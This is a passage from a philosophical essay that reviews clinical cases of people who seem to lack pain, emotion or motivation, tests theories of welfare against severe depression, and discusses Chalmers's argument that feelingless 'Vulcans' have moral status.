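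At most, she comes close to lacking unpleasant feelings, and the evidence for even that is less complete than it looks. Both questionnaires cover only symptoms from the previous two weeks, so a contented person with an ordinary capacity for grief could easily score zero after a good fortnight. Habib and colleagues found that her response to painful heat was reduced, but they report no comparable test of fear or sadness. They also record that a dose of morphine left her with severe nausea and vomiting for two days, but not whether she minded the nausea, which is usually among the most unpleasant bodily feelings.

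### Patients who report an empty mind

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can cause a much greater loss, which doctors call auto-activation deficit or loss of psychic self-activation. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* classes it as the most severe form of apathy. Patients do not start actions or thoughts by themselves, but they can still do a good deal when someone prompts them.

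*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-year follow-up of LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose heroin overdose had stopped his circulation and left him in a coma for 15 days. Afterwards, he neither talked nor began any activity unless someone spoke to him. When asked what was in his mind, he described complete emptiness. He said he had no feelings, though he thought he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation, and his doctors could not provoke any.

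He was clearly conscious and could think when asked to. Fifteen months after the overdose he scored 99 on a standard test of reasoning, where the average is 100, although he did badly on tests of memory and planning. He was not significantly depressed. Three drugs, including levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, did not relieve his inertia.

He then partly recovered. Between months 15 and 36, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75%. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly, reported more emotion and mental activity, and began to report dreams again, but his planning barely improved. Riveros and colleagues attribute the difference to the location of the damage, which was worst in the upper part of the basal ganglia and largely spared a lower region involved in motivation.

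Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, report a less extreme case. KD was an outgoing man of 41 until strokes damaged his basal ganglia on both sides. He lost his job and couldn't rouse himself to claim unemployment benefit. He had been a music enthusiast, but after moving to a new flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered", whereas the depressed woman in the earlier example did play the record. KD's scores on three depression scales were not in the depressed range.

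Adam and colleagues measured how quickly KD moved his eyes to a target on the left or right of a screen. For a run of trials only one side paid money, and then the paying side changed. Healthy people took 206 milliseconds on average to look towards the paying side and 219 towards the other. KD took 235 and 236. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, he took 211 milliseconds towards the paying side and 238 towards the other. When he later spent four weeks without medication, the difference was no longer statistically significant. It returned when he took ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors. He also talked more freely on the drug, took more interest in events and found a job.

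KD's results show that the prospect of reward no longer motivated him and that drugs could restore that motivation. They do not show whether he would have enjoyed the money or the music, so his case is evidence about wanting more than about liking. LD is the better candidate for a Vulcan because he denied having feelings of any kind.

### The prisoners Frankl described

Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps, described prisoners who lay on their bunks and would not get up for roll call, for food or to use the washroom. Threats no longer frightened them, and they accepted punishments "dully and indifferently, without seeming to feel them". Frankl called this state *melancholia anesthetica*. Tully (2017) quotes his account in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* and takes it to be a real case of a person left with no desires.

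Frankl's description, which he qualified with the word "seeming", is the weakest evidence here. Nobody tested these men and women or could ask them afterwards, under better conditions, what it had been like. They were also starving, exhausted and often ill. A person that weak may feel a blow keenly but have no strength to react, or may have learned that reacting brings another blow.

The table sets the cases side by side.

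| Case | Pleasure | Distress | Motivation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | No general loss reported | Little or no bodily pain; painful emotions remain | No general loss, but no pain to prompt care of injuries | Lifelong, though naloxone increased pain in two of three people tested |
| Pain asymbolia | Apparently present | Little or none from pain or threats | Present, but little urge to escape harm | In some of Schilder's patients |
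| Jo Cameron | Present | Little or no pain, fear or low mood reported | Present | None; the trait is lifelong |
| LD (auto-activation deficit) | Denied at first | Denied at first | Almost none without prompting | Large but partial by three years |
| KD (apathy after strokes) | Less interest; enjoyment untested | Not depressed; little concern about his condition | Greatly reduced | On dopamine drugs; test results worsened without them |
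| Frankl's prisoners | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | No follow-up reported |

The people who seem to feel least also do least, whereas Chalmers's Vulcans pursue science and help their neighbours. Brain damage and starvation can weaken several capacities at once, so the human cases don't show that losing feeling causes the inertia, or that motivation requires feeling. LD completed long batteries of tests at a time when he appeared to feel nothing. If he really did feel nothing, he could act without feeling, at least when somebody else supplied the goal.

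### What would show that feeling is gone

A person's own report is the natural starting point, since nobody else has direct access to the feeling, but it is not decisive. LD's memory was poor, and someone asked about his feelings has to remember them. Three years after the overdose he said that his compulsive habits had gone, but his score on a scale for such symptoms had not changed. People who have lacked a feeling from birth have nothing to compare their experience with. Jahn and Steinberg retell a 1955 magazine story about an eight-year-old boy who had never felt pain. He held out his bleeding hand to his father and asked whether it hurt.

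Bodily reactions can make people seem to feel less or more than they do. LD had a flat voice and later developed a movement disorder that stiffened his face, so he may have felt more than he could show. Gerrans describes the opposite pattern in patients lobotomised for chronic pain. Their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were intact or even exaggerated, but pain no longer troubled them. A change in heart rate is harder to fake than a grimace, but it is better evidence of arousal than of valence, since a heart may race from delight, fear or climbing stairs.

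Choices are informative because feelings normally affect what people seek and avoid. *Disconnecting force from money* describes a test that compares how hard patients with auto-activation deficit squeeze a grip when instructed to and when they can win money. Patients who squeeze well on instruction but not for money have the strength and understand the task, so the reward must be failing to motivate them. This result still concerns only wanting. The man who felt tingling avoided burns sensibly without finding the tingling unpleasant, so avoiding harm doesn't prove distress.

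To rule out a weak capacity, researchers would have to try strong stimuli, and many of them. Suppose a patient responds to a certain kind of event with probability *p*, independently each time, and doctors try it *n* times. The chance that they see no response at all is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 0.26, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard ten failures are still compatible with a patient who responds about one time in four. After thirty failures, the highest compatible rate would be about one in ten. These limits apply only to the kind of event that the doctors tried. A man who doesn't respond to jokes or pinpricks might respond to the death of his mother, and LD himself suspected that he would need something on that scale, which no doctor could arrange.

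A scan showing that the relevant brain systems are destroyed does not prove that a person lacks feeling. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, describe Roger, who had lost 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala to a viral infection. Many researchers regarded these regions as the basis of pain's unpleasantness, which implied that Roger should mind pain very little, yet his emotional awareness of pain was preserved.

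Feinstein and colleagues put his hand into water at 0°C on four days, behind a curtain and without telling him whether the water would be cold or warm. He pulled it out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His pain ratings peaked at 10 out of 10 in three of the four trials and at 8.7 in the other. He rated warm water at or near zero. His face, voice and bodily responses matched his ratings. The healthy men were much younger on average, so the comparison is rough, but he clearly found the cold water very unpleasant.

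The result also weakens the standard explanation of asymbolia. Feinstein and colleagues point out that doctors tested the six patients from 1988 soon after their strokes, that the damage often extended beyond the insula, and that no later study has replicated the finding. A more recent review, *Pain Perception and Modulation*, still says that damage to the insula produces asymbolia in some cases. This could be consistent with Feinstein's result if the asymbolia is temporary or depends on damage to neighbouring tissue.

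Anatomy is a much better guide to pain from the skin than to feeling in general. If a person never developed the nerve cells that detect a burn, there are no signals for a drug to unblock. Nobody knows of a comparable set of cells whose absence would rule out all pleasure and distress.

Recovery is the strongest evidence that a capacity was not permanently lost. But LD's improvement doesn't show whether he had faint feelings in the early months that he couldn't notice or report, or no feelings at all until his brain had partly healed. Whether his recovery implies that he still had the capacity for feeling in the meantime depends on what "capacity" means.

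### Mistaking suppressed feeling for absent feeling, and the reverse

An observer can conclude that feeling is absent when it is only suppressed. This is the easier mistake to discover, because one clear response is enough. A few minutes of heat and a dose of naloxone revealed the mistake in the case of the woman with no working sodium channel, even though medical writers describe her condition as a complete absence of pain. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function*, for instance, says that the condition is considered irreversible. In LD's case the discovery took years, and a doctor who had met him only during the first 15 months could reasonably have concluded that his emotions were gone for good.

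One failed treatment is weak evidence that a person lacks feeling altogether. Levodopa did nothing for LD, who later improved without it, but it changed KD's test results within an hour. This may be partly because KD's dopamine supply was intact, as scans had shown.

The opposite mistake is to assume that feeling must be there, hidden or blocked, when there is none. Anna H. is a possible example. A visitor who saw her grimace and heard her say that it hurt would have assumed that she was suffering bravely. Her doctors found reason to doubt this only when she then offered them another place to prick. The man who felt tingling may be another example. Naloxone revealed no blocked pain in him, although it was natural to expect some after the drug had worked in two other people.

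But his result doesn't prove that he had none. He received one drug and faced one kind of stimulus, and he is less sensitive than usual to ordinary warmth and cold. The second mistake is hard to expose because a defender of hidden feeling can always suggest another drug or a stronger stimulus, even though each failure to bring out a feeling makes its absence more likely. The suggestion eventually becomes unreasonable, particularly if the person can speak clearly, has been stable for years and shows no sign of feeling in words, body or choices. None of the people in the table meets that standard for feeling as a whole.

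### Testing Chalmers's remark

None of these cases refutes Chalmers's remark. People with insensitivity to pain still have painful emotions, and Cameron enjoys her life. Anna H. lacked a normal reaction to pain and danger, but she seems to have had other feelings. KD's tests never measured enjoyment, so they can't show that it was absent.

LD in his first months and Frankl's prisoners are the only ones who might have had no feeling at all. There is too little evidence to say whether the prisoners did, but there is more about LD, and some of it counts against complete absence. He expected that an extreme situation might move him, and he had mild habits of counting and checking. People often check things because leaving them unchecked makes them uneasy, although the habit may not involve unease in a patient with his kind of brain damage. He could have been without feeling for a time, but the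 case report doesn't establish that he was.

No documented person clearly qualifies, which is all that Chalmers claimed, but such a person could still exist. Cameron was 66 before any doctor recognised her condition, despite a lifetime of burns and cuts that she hadn't felt, and Habib and colleagues think there are probably others like her. A human Vulcan with normal sensations would be harder to notice because she would not have these injuries. She would also feel no distress that might lead her to see a doctor. If she kept a job, met her obligations and had learned to say she was fine, doctors would have no obvious reason to look for her condition.

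## How theories of welfare judge severe depression

Nobody has identified a clear case of a human Vulcan, but doctors see severely depressed people every day. Almost everyone agrees that these people are badly off, and a theory of welfare should explain why. This is easy while a patient is suffering, but much harder if she stops suffering because she no longer feels anything, and harder still if she also stops wanting anything.

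The woman with the record can be the test case for every theory. Suppose her depression deepens over a year, and she loses most of her pleasure first, then the rest of her feelings, and finally her desires. Few patients, if any, lose all of these, but theories of welfare that agree about the early months can disagree about the last ones.

### Losing pleasure while distress remains

A hedonist might score three of the woman's days like this, using invented figures.

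| Day | Pleasure | Displeasure | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the illness | +40 | −25 | +15 |
| Depressed | +8 | −25 | −17 |
| Completely numb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the depressed day, the woman has the same headache, quarrel with her landlord and money worries as before, and they upset her no more than they used to. Her pleasure in music and company used to outweigh these troubles, which now make up most of what she feels. Losing 32 points of pleasure is enough to turn a good day into a bad one. A hedonist can therefore explain why she is worse off in the usual clinical picture, in which positive feeling fades but negative feeling remains. If her distress also grew, the balance would be even lower.

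Hedonists need to count displeasure and not just pain, or they will miss much of the unpleasantness of depression. Heathwood (2022) points out in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* that nausea, dizziness and fatigue are typically unpleasant without being painful.

The numb day contains no pleasure or pain, so hedonists have to call it neutral in itself. Heathwood, following Shelly Kagan, calls something a robust bad if it is bad in its own right and not merely worse than some alternative. Unlike agony, a lack of pleasure is not a robust bad, because otherwise every dreamless night would be bad for the sleeper. John Stuart Mill, however, listed lack of pleasure alongside pain as something bad.

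How bad the numbness is for the woman then depends on what she would have felt otherwise. A hundred numb days leave her 1,500 points worse off than if she had been well, but 1,700 points better off than if she had spent them in the earlier stage of her depression. Hedonism therefore implies that a drug that removed all her feelings would do her good if nothing else worked, which many people will find hard to accept.

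A thought experiment in Fanciullo's *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* is compatible with a welfare level of zero but does not establish it. He imagines a person whose life lasts one day, spent staring at a wall without emotion. He judges that a day-long life of joy would be better and one of dread would be worse. Hedonists would agree, but so would someone who thought the blank day slightly bad, since the judgment only requires that day to fall somewhere between dread and joy. The case also differs from that of the woman, who used to love music, because the person at the wall has lost nothing.

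The zero applies only if she really feels nothing. A patient who is horrified by her own numbness still has displeasure to count.

### A person who wants nothing

A desire theorist can find something bad in the numb days if the woman still wants something. If she wants to see her sister but can't face the journey, the day has gone worse for her, even if she feels nothing about it. This assumes for now that she can want something without feeling, which philosophers disagree about.

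Tully asks what happens when a person wants nothing. He starts with an essay by Andrew Solomon, whose first novel was published to good reviews while he was depressed. Solomon had dreamed of this all his life, but he didn't care. Later, even lunch seemed an enormous effort, because he would have to get the food out, put it on a plate, cut it up, chew it and swallow it. Tully thinks this kind of apathy can reinforce itself. Someone who enjoys an activity less will expect less from it next time and feel less drawn to it, until eventually the desire is gone. If this happened with everything the person wanted, they would have no desires left.

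In a simple desire theory, a person's welfare at a given time is

*strength of desires met − strength of desires unmet*

Tully's simple version counts only the woman's current desires about the present. Suppose that before her illness, the strengths of her met desires added up to 12 and those of her unmet desires to 10, for a score of +2. Now she wants only to lie in the dark and be left alone. These desires have a strength of 3 and are met, so she scores +3. By this measure, her illness has made her slightly better off.

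Spaid (2020) presses this objection in a doctoral dissertation, arguing that people with clinical depression have almost no desires and satisfy nearly all the ones they have, so a desire theorist seems bound to call them relatively well off. This description is too strong for depressed people in general, because the patients in the taste experiment wanted the snacks almost as much as healthy people did. It may still fit some of the most severely ill.

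If the woman's desires disappear altogether, her score is zero. Tully calls this the problem of absent desires, and he thinks it involves more than a misleading score. If having desires makes someone a welfare subject, nothing can go well or badly for a person without any. It would follow that releasing her from a prison camp would not benefit her and that beating her would not harm her. Tully finds these conclusions absurd. The depressed person is alive and aware of her surroundings, so such conclusions are harder to accept about her than about the dead, who no longer exist, or even about patients in a persistent vegetative state, who have no experiences.

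Tully believes that some of the prisoners Frankl described had reached this state. The evidence for that is weak, but his argument doesn't strictly need it to be true, because a good theory of welfare should also give sensible results for people who might exist. The example's effect on our reactions matters more. Anyone who pictures those prisoners also pictures hunger, cold and beatings, and may be responding to suffering that the argument is supposed to leave out.

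### Wanting to get out of bed

Brendan de Kenessey, a philosopher who has been hospitalized with depression, is baffled by the idea that severely depressed people have no desires. In *Depression and the Good* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he recalls lying in bed when he "desperately wanted to get up" but felt as unable to as if he had been handcuffed to the bedposts. He traces his depression to another strong desire, to be known as a great philosopher like Kant or Plato, and to his inability to accept that this wasn't happening. A desire theorist can easily explain what was bad for him, since he strongly wanted two things and got neither.

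*Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) uses this kind of testimony to defend desire theories. Tully treats the loss of both motivation and enjoyment as a sign that the desire has gone. Mariqueo-Russell thinks that depression often leaves the desire in place but weakens its power to motivate the person. He cites a man who feared how he would react to the emotion of his son's wedding. The man had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it to prepare himself. When the day came he couldn't get out of bed, and it broke his heart. Mariqueo-Russell argues that it would be perverse to insist that the man didn't really want to go.

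Suppose the father's desire to attend the wedding has a strength of 9 and his desire to stay in bed has a strength of 2, but because of depression the first desire barely motivates him. He stays in bed. His score is 2 − 9 = −7, a very bad day for him. If a desire's strength were just how much it motivates him, he would have done what he wanted most, and a desire theorist would have to count the day as a success.

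Mariqueo-Russell gives other examples in which desire and motivation don't match. People forget to pay off a credit card even though they very much want to, and angry drivers shout at strangers because of desires that vanish a minute later. He thinks his view conflicts only with some motivational theories of desire, such as the theory that a desire is nothing more than motivation.

An opponent could say that the father had a stronger aversion to the wedding, because he expected the emotion to upset him. This is quite plausible in his case, but less so for people who can't get out of bed and report no dread of anything, just a lack of drive.

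If Mariqueo-Russell is right, the laboratory findings of reduced wanting are weaker evidence of reduced desire than they seem, because they concern motivation. A patient could show little wanting in Berridge's sense and still desire as much as ever.

The evidence that desire survives is mostly testimony, though, and a patient who longs to recover is probably more likely to write about it than one who doesn't care. Spaid imagines a patient, Jane, who understands that an effective treatment would bring back her desires and joys but refuses it because she believes that nothing is worth doing. According to Mariqueo-Russell, Spaid supports the example with plenty of testimony from people with depression. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that Jane may want to be badly off, perhaps because she thinks so little of herself, and that this desire is frustrating her other ones. He admits that the example is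 a little contrived and that more specific self-destructive desires are probably much more common. But Jane could refuse the treatment without any such desire, simply because she sees no reason to make the effort. Mariqueo-Russell accepts that some people may lack all, or almost all, desires, so his defence does not solve Tully's problem.

### Looking for other desires to count

When the woman no longer wants anything from her life, a desire theorist can appeal to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. She may have stopped wanting to hear music but still want to want it. Tully agrees that people with milder depression often have frustrated desires of this kind. But animals and small children can also become depressed, and they probably can't think about their own desires. Profound depression is surely bad for a mistreated dog, and second-order desires can't be the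 reason. Such desires may still partly explain why depression is bad for many adults, but not for an adult who has lost them too.

On another theory, proposed by Peter Railton, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of that person would want for her. This explains why a slice of pie isn't good for a man who wants it without knowing that he is allergic to it. The theory seems to handle the woman's case too, since her ideal self would know that treatment could let her enjoy music again.

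Tully replies that an ideal self has to start from the real person's desires and improve them, and the woman has none. Her ideal self may know for certain that she would enjoy concerts again, but Tully sees no reason why it would care about this if the real woman doesn't. His reply relies on the view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs and reasoning alone can't produce a new basic desire. People can reject the reply if they think a rational person can come to want something just by seeing that it is worthwhile.

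Even then, idealising can conflict with the resonance constraint, the claim that nothing is good for a being unless it connects with what that being cares about. Many philosophers accept this constraint, but an ideal self might recommend a life that does not appeal to the real woman and that nothing could bring her to want. Tully thinks that a desire theorist who idealises must weaken the constraint or give it up.

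Tully argues against counting the woman's past desires, even though she once cared about music. He used to want to listen to bad pop music from the 1990s, but hearing it now would do him no good. Similarly, if he had once wanted to be an astronaut but no longer cared, he would not be worse off for never having become one. He adds that if unmet desires could still harm people who had given them up, there would be no point in the old advice, found in Epicurus, to give up desires that are hard to satisfy.

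In Tully's examples, people outgrow their desires, whereas the woman lost hers to illness. A desire theorist could count only desires lost to illness. But the theorist would then have to explain why it matters how a desire was lost, and couldn't simply appeal to the fact that depression is bad for people, because the theory is supposed to explain that fact.

### Favourite foods and masked desires

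Perhaps the desires are still there but depression keeps them from having their usual effects, which would make them what philosophers call masked dispositions. This would explain why most desires come back much as they were when people recover, since it is very unlikely that everyone rebuilt them from scratch. Tully answers that many desires don't come back, and that recovery is often slow enough for people to rebuild some of them. It is hard to tell a masked disposition from a lost one, but Tully has a further argument that applies even if the desires are only masked.

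Tully imagines that he is mildly depressed and has lost his taste for lasagne, his favourite food. His desire for it is masked, so he isn't aware of it and it doesn't influence what he does. A friend who doesn't know this makes lasagne to cheer him up. He tastes the rich cheese and acidic tomato sauce but gets no pleasure from them. Tully can't see that this dinner is any better for him than an equally nutritious pasta dish that he never particularly liked. It also doesn't seem bad for him if the friend has to work late and never makes the lasagne. He concludes that getting or missing the object of a masked desire makes no difference to a person's welfare.

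Mariqueo-Russell offers several answers. People can get what they want without feeling satisfied, for instance when they never learn that they got it, though he doesn't think this is enough by itself. A better answer is that Tully may have wanted to enjoy lasagne, not merely to eat it. In that case he didn't get what he wanted, because depression had removed the enjoyment. Tully may also have lost the desire. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this in some cases, because losing a few desires can be harmless while depression harms people by frustrating other desires.

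Yu (2025) defends masked desires more directly in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*. Yu argues that Tully's problem arises only in affectless depression, in which the person has no positive or negative feelings, so it could apply to far fewer patients. Someone who feels dreadful presumably wants not to feel that way, and a desire theorist can count the frustration of that desire as bad for them. Even in affectless depression, Yu thinks that people plausibly keep desires in the form of dispositions to act or feel in certain ways. Depression masks these desires, but their frustration is still bad for the person.

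Yu's view conflicts with Tully's judgement about the lasagne, but dinner may be too small a matter to settle the dispute, and Tully himself allows that the benefit might be too slight to notice. Suppose instead that the woman's daughter is badly injured while the woman is completely numb. The news would have devastated her a year ago, and will if she recovers. It is much easier to believe that the injury is bad for the mother now than that missing the lasagne is. But an opponent can reply that the injury is bad for her because of her relationship with her daughter, regardless of what she wants, so the example gives Yu only limited support.

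### Getting what one is averse to

The simple desire theory holds that only unmet desires are bad for a person. Heathwood argues that what is actually bad for a person is getting something they are averse to. The woman who wanted only to lie in the dark had a score of +3 from her desires, but she may also be strongly averse to her exhaustion and dread. If these aversions have a strength of 20, her score is −17, and Spaid's objection no longer applies to her.

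Heathwood's proposal makes a difference only if being averse to something differs from wanting it not to happen. To argue that it does, he imagines a very simple mind that can perceive what is in front of it but can't think about anything absent. It tastes something foul and is averse to the taste, but it can't want the taste to be absent because it can't form that thought. The experience is still bad for it, so unmet desires can't be the only thing that is bad. A desire theorist could similarly say that the depressed dog may be averse to how it feels without having any thoughts about its own desires.

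Heathwood finds it harder to decide whether unmet desires are bad as well. A person who wants sunshine on a cloudy day seems worse off than one who doesn't care about the weather, but we may be imagining that the first person also dislikes the clouds. To separate unmet desire from aversion, he describes a train passenger who hears a rumour of free beer and would love one, but doesn't mind when the rumour turns out to be false. The passenger has missed something good, but it is not obvious that anything bad has happened. Heathwood tentatively concludes that aversion is the only source of ill-being in a desire theory. If he is right, de Kenessey's mornings in bed were bad for him because he hated being stuck there, and his unmet longing to get up did not make them worse.

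Fanciullo objects that aversion can't explain why even ordinary bad feelings are bad for people. On Heathwood's view, disappointment is bad for someone only if she is averse to it. But according to Fanciullo, people feel anxiety or dread when they are aware of getting something they are averse to. Every harmful disappointment would then come with anxiety, which would need another aversion to make it bad, and so on without end. People are often disappointed without having this series of feelings. A defender of Heathwood could reply that disliking a feeling need not produce a second feeling, because the dislike may be part of what makes the first one unpleasant. Fanciullo thinks some version of the desire theory might escape his argument.

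Appealing to aversions helps little once the woman feels nothing, if the relevant aversions are felt. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks that only genuine attraction matters for welfare. The corresponding aversion is a feeling of being put off, which a completely numb patient lacks. Mariqueo-Russell doubts that welfare depends only on felt desire. People with mild anhedonia may pursue their aims without much enthusiasm, and it would be strange if success never made their lives better.

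Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, reach a similar point from a goal-based theory. They use aversions to explain why pain and nausea are bad for people. They then argue that this explanation brings out a different problem, the person so depressed that they have no goals or desires at all. They think a goal theory can also explain why this condition is bad if it draws on empirical psychology, but they treat this as a separate task, for which aversion alone is not enough.

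A theorist might also combine the two approaches, holding that getting what one wants is good for a person and that pain is bad for a person regardless of what they want. Tully finds it odd to explain doing well and doing badly by unrelated things, since they are opposites. He also points out that on such a theory nothing could benefit a person who wants nothing. This is the more serious difficulty, since most people think that treatment would benefit such a person.

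### Accepting that the condition is neutral

A desire theorist can also accept Tully's result and deny that it is absurd. On this view, a person with no desires is neither well off nor badly off, although whoever drove her into that condition may have harmed her terribly. Tully concedes that he has no conclusive argument against this, but he can't believe that the prisoners wouldn't benefit from being free or be harmed by being beaten. He adds that some philosophers think facts about welfare alone determine which actions are right. If they also accepted his result, they would have to conclude that beating these prisoners was not wrong.

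Mariqueo-Russell makes the result easier to accept by comparing depression with death. Many philosophers think that death is bad for people because of the good things it prevents, not because being dead is unpleasant. In the same way, depression may prevent the woman from forming new desires and fulfilling them. If a healthy day would have been worth +2 to her, she misses out on 200 points over a hundred days without desires. On this account, treatment could benefit her even though she doesn't want it now, because the benefit comes later, when she has desires again. The account could also explain why a beating would harm her, but only if the beating leads to pain or injury that she later minds.

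Mariqueo-Russell admits that the comparison shows only that she is worse off than she might have been, not that she is badly off. But he isn't sure that a person who truly has no desires is badly off, since she seems better off than someone with many frustrated desires. He also thinks that philosophers should test theories of welfare mainly against clear and typical cases of harm, and that a total lack of desire is neither clear nor typical.

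Tully appeals to the fact that no healthy person would choose to change places with the prisoners. Hedonists and desire theorists can agree, because a person whose days are worth +15 has good reason to refuse a life worth zero. Her refusal shows only that the condition is worse than health. The choice of someone whose days are worth −17 would be more revealing. Tully mentions in a footnote that other prisoners might rationally have preferred to change places with those who no longer seemed to feel pain, but he sets the question aside.

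### The objective list and its cost

Tully suggests that an objective-list theory may do better, because the prisoners lacked most of the good things on any plausible list and had many of the bad ones. The same can be true of the woman, who in her last stage doesn't see friends, learn anything or take part in music. These are losses whether or not she feels or wants anything, so a list theorist can explain why she is much worse off than she was.

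To show that she is badly off, and not merely missing out on goods, the theorist also needs a list of robust bads. Heathwood points out that counting ignorance as the bad that matches knowledge would make every life infinitely bad, because even the most knowledgeable person is ignorant of infinitely many truths. False or unjustified beliefs are better candidates, and depressed people often have some, such as the conviction that they are worthless. Isolation might also belong on the list. A patient indifferent to everything may have fewer false beliefs about herself than one in despair, so the theory's verdict on her may depend on which bads are listed.

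In a later work, *Parsing the Blues*, Tully (2018) argues that a central harm of depression is that it undermines the values or cares that form the core of a person's self. This makes her less able to act effectively and drains her life of meaning for her. His answer applies to the woman even after her distress has gone. One can still ask whether losing one's cares is bad in itself or only the loss of something good. It seems worse than a mere lack because it damages something she had already built, but this reasoning would not apply to a being that had never cared about anything.

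An objective list theory can count something as good for a person who does not care about it. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes this as a risk of being "overly alienating". Suppose that a friend visits the woman every week and reads to her from a history of the piano. A list theorist may have to say that her life is going better because she has friendship and knowledge, although she cares about neither. That violates the resonance constraint. Hybrid theories avoid the problem by counting a thing as good for a person only if it is valuable and she has a favourable attitude to it. But they then imply that nothing is good for a person who has no favourable attitudes, which is Tully's problem again.

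Indifference that comes from illness may deserve less weight than a healthy person's settled lack of interest. When de Kenessey visited the Grand Canyon during his first depression, the view looked as flat to him as the painted background of an old film. He describes himself as blind to its beauty, which implies that the view was still beautiful. He had strong desires while he was depressed, but he doesn't think value depends on desire. He thinks the right way to relate to good things is to appreciate them, and that depression takes away the ability to do so.

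Standing in front of the canyon still did very little for him. A list theorist can explain this by saying that the good is appreciating beauty, not just seeing it, and that friendship likewise requires caring about the friend. This makes the list less alienating, but it also means that the woman gets nothing from her friend's visits until she can care about the friend again.

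## The argument that Vulcans can be harmed

In the imagined last stage of her depression, the woman with the record felt and wanted nothing. The Vulcan that Chalmers imagines also feels nothing, but it works on scientific problems or helps its family, and somebody could stop it. He thinks this makes it matter morally about as much as a human being. He began presenting the argument in 2020, and it is the first chapter of *The Importance of Being Conscious* (2026), a collection from Oxford University Press. The German bookseller jpc listed the book for release on 3 December 2026, so it should now be in print.

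The two earlier thought experiments had narrower purposes. Strawson used his unfeeling Aldebaranians to study how desire relates to feeling. Carruthers was closer to Chalmers's question, since he argued that Phenumb has moral status even though no feeling accompanies his desires. But Phenumb can feel pain, so an affective sentientist can agree that he matters and attribute his moral status to that capacity. This explanation doesn't apply to a Vulcan, who feels no pain.

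### Zombies, Vulcans and an hour's drive

Chalmers starts with zombies to find out how much consciousness matters. He imagines having to choose whether a runaway trolley hits one conscious human or five zombies. He would save the human, and feels this fairly strongly, or more strongly still if there is only one zombie. If zombies mattered as much as people, sacrificing five of them to save one human would be a terrible choice, so consciousness seems to matter a great deal.

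He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, even leaving aside any use the zombies might be to others. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Suppose there is a probability *p* that zombies matter as much as chickens. Letting *n* zombies die then has an expected cost, measured in chickens, of

*p × n*

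With *p* at one in a thousand, a thousand zombies already balance one chicken. A planet of eight billion would balance eight million.

He then puts a human on one track and five Vulcans on the other. This time he would save the five. He also says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save yourself an hour's drive.

These two judgements don't show that a Vulcan matters as much as a human. If the moral weights of lives simply add up, preferring five Vulcans to one human implies only that each Vulcan has more than a fifth of a human's weight. Refusing to kill a Vulcan to save an hour shows less, since most people would also refuse to kill a dog for that reason. Chalmers relies on a further case, with one human and one Vulcan, to argue for rough equality. He allows that feeling could decide the choice between them, depending perhaps on whether the human faces a life of joy or of suffering.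 But he thinks that killing the Vulcan would be about as serious as killing the human, and much worse than killing an animal such as a chicken. He would say the same even if the death made no difference to anyone else.

He concludes that affective sentientism is false, because a being without the capacity for feeling can have moral status, even full moral status. His case begins with these judgements, and he adds an argument from people whose feelings are very faint. He does not claim that Vulcans have good lives. He thinks their experience is greatly impoverished, and he would never choose to become one.

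Chalmers's caution about zombies makes the Vulcan cases harder to interpret, because the same caution could lead people to his verdicts even if they think his view is probably wrong. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a Vulcan matters as much as a human and a 70% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Five Vulcans then have an expected weight of 1.5 humans, so you should save them over one human. You would need far less confidence that Vulcans matter to refuse to kill one to save an hour's drive.

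Philosophers also disagree about whether a being without feelings can be harmed. The ethicist David DeGrazia imagines angels who are conscious but have no feelings, and who aim to do certain things because they are right. He thinks that a being with no emotional concern for whether its aims succeed has nothing at stake. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd finds this somewhat compelling, because an angel or a Vulcan might be morally no different from a supercomputer that solves hard problems, which nobody need worry about turning off. But he finds Chalmers's opposite judgement somewhat compelling too. Since both judgements can seem plausible, it helps to ask what could explain each one.

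### Whether every experience has some valence

One way to resist the argument is to deny that Vulcans are possible. Shepherd suggests that a defender of this objection might point to the sense of mental effort, curiosity, and the ease with which some thoughts come. A Vulcan mathematician, for example, would have to struggle through a long proof without finding it even slightly tedious or interesting.

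Against this, Chalmers appeals partly to the neutral point in standard models of affect. This gives him less support than he needs, because a person who feels neutral may still be using a capacity that a Vulcan lacks, just as a thermometer that reads zero is still measuring temperature. But if some human experiences have no valence at all, as he also thinks, it is hard to see why a being couldn't have only experiences of that kind.

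Shepherd agrees that human thinking is full of valence, but the objection requires that thought and valence go together in every possible mind. He thinks this would be hard to show, since people have little trouble talking about unconscious desires and preferences, and about satisfying them. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, who also defends the moral status of Vulcans, is undecided whether they are possible.

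### Desire without feeling

A more serious objection is that Vulcans, though conscious, don't want anything. On affective theories of desire, to want something is partly to be pleased at getting it or at the prospect of getting it, so a being incapable of pleasure would have no desires. According to this objection, a being with no desires has no interests, and therefore no moral status.

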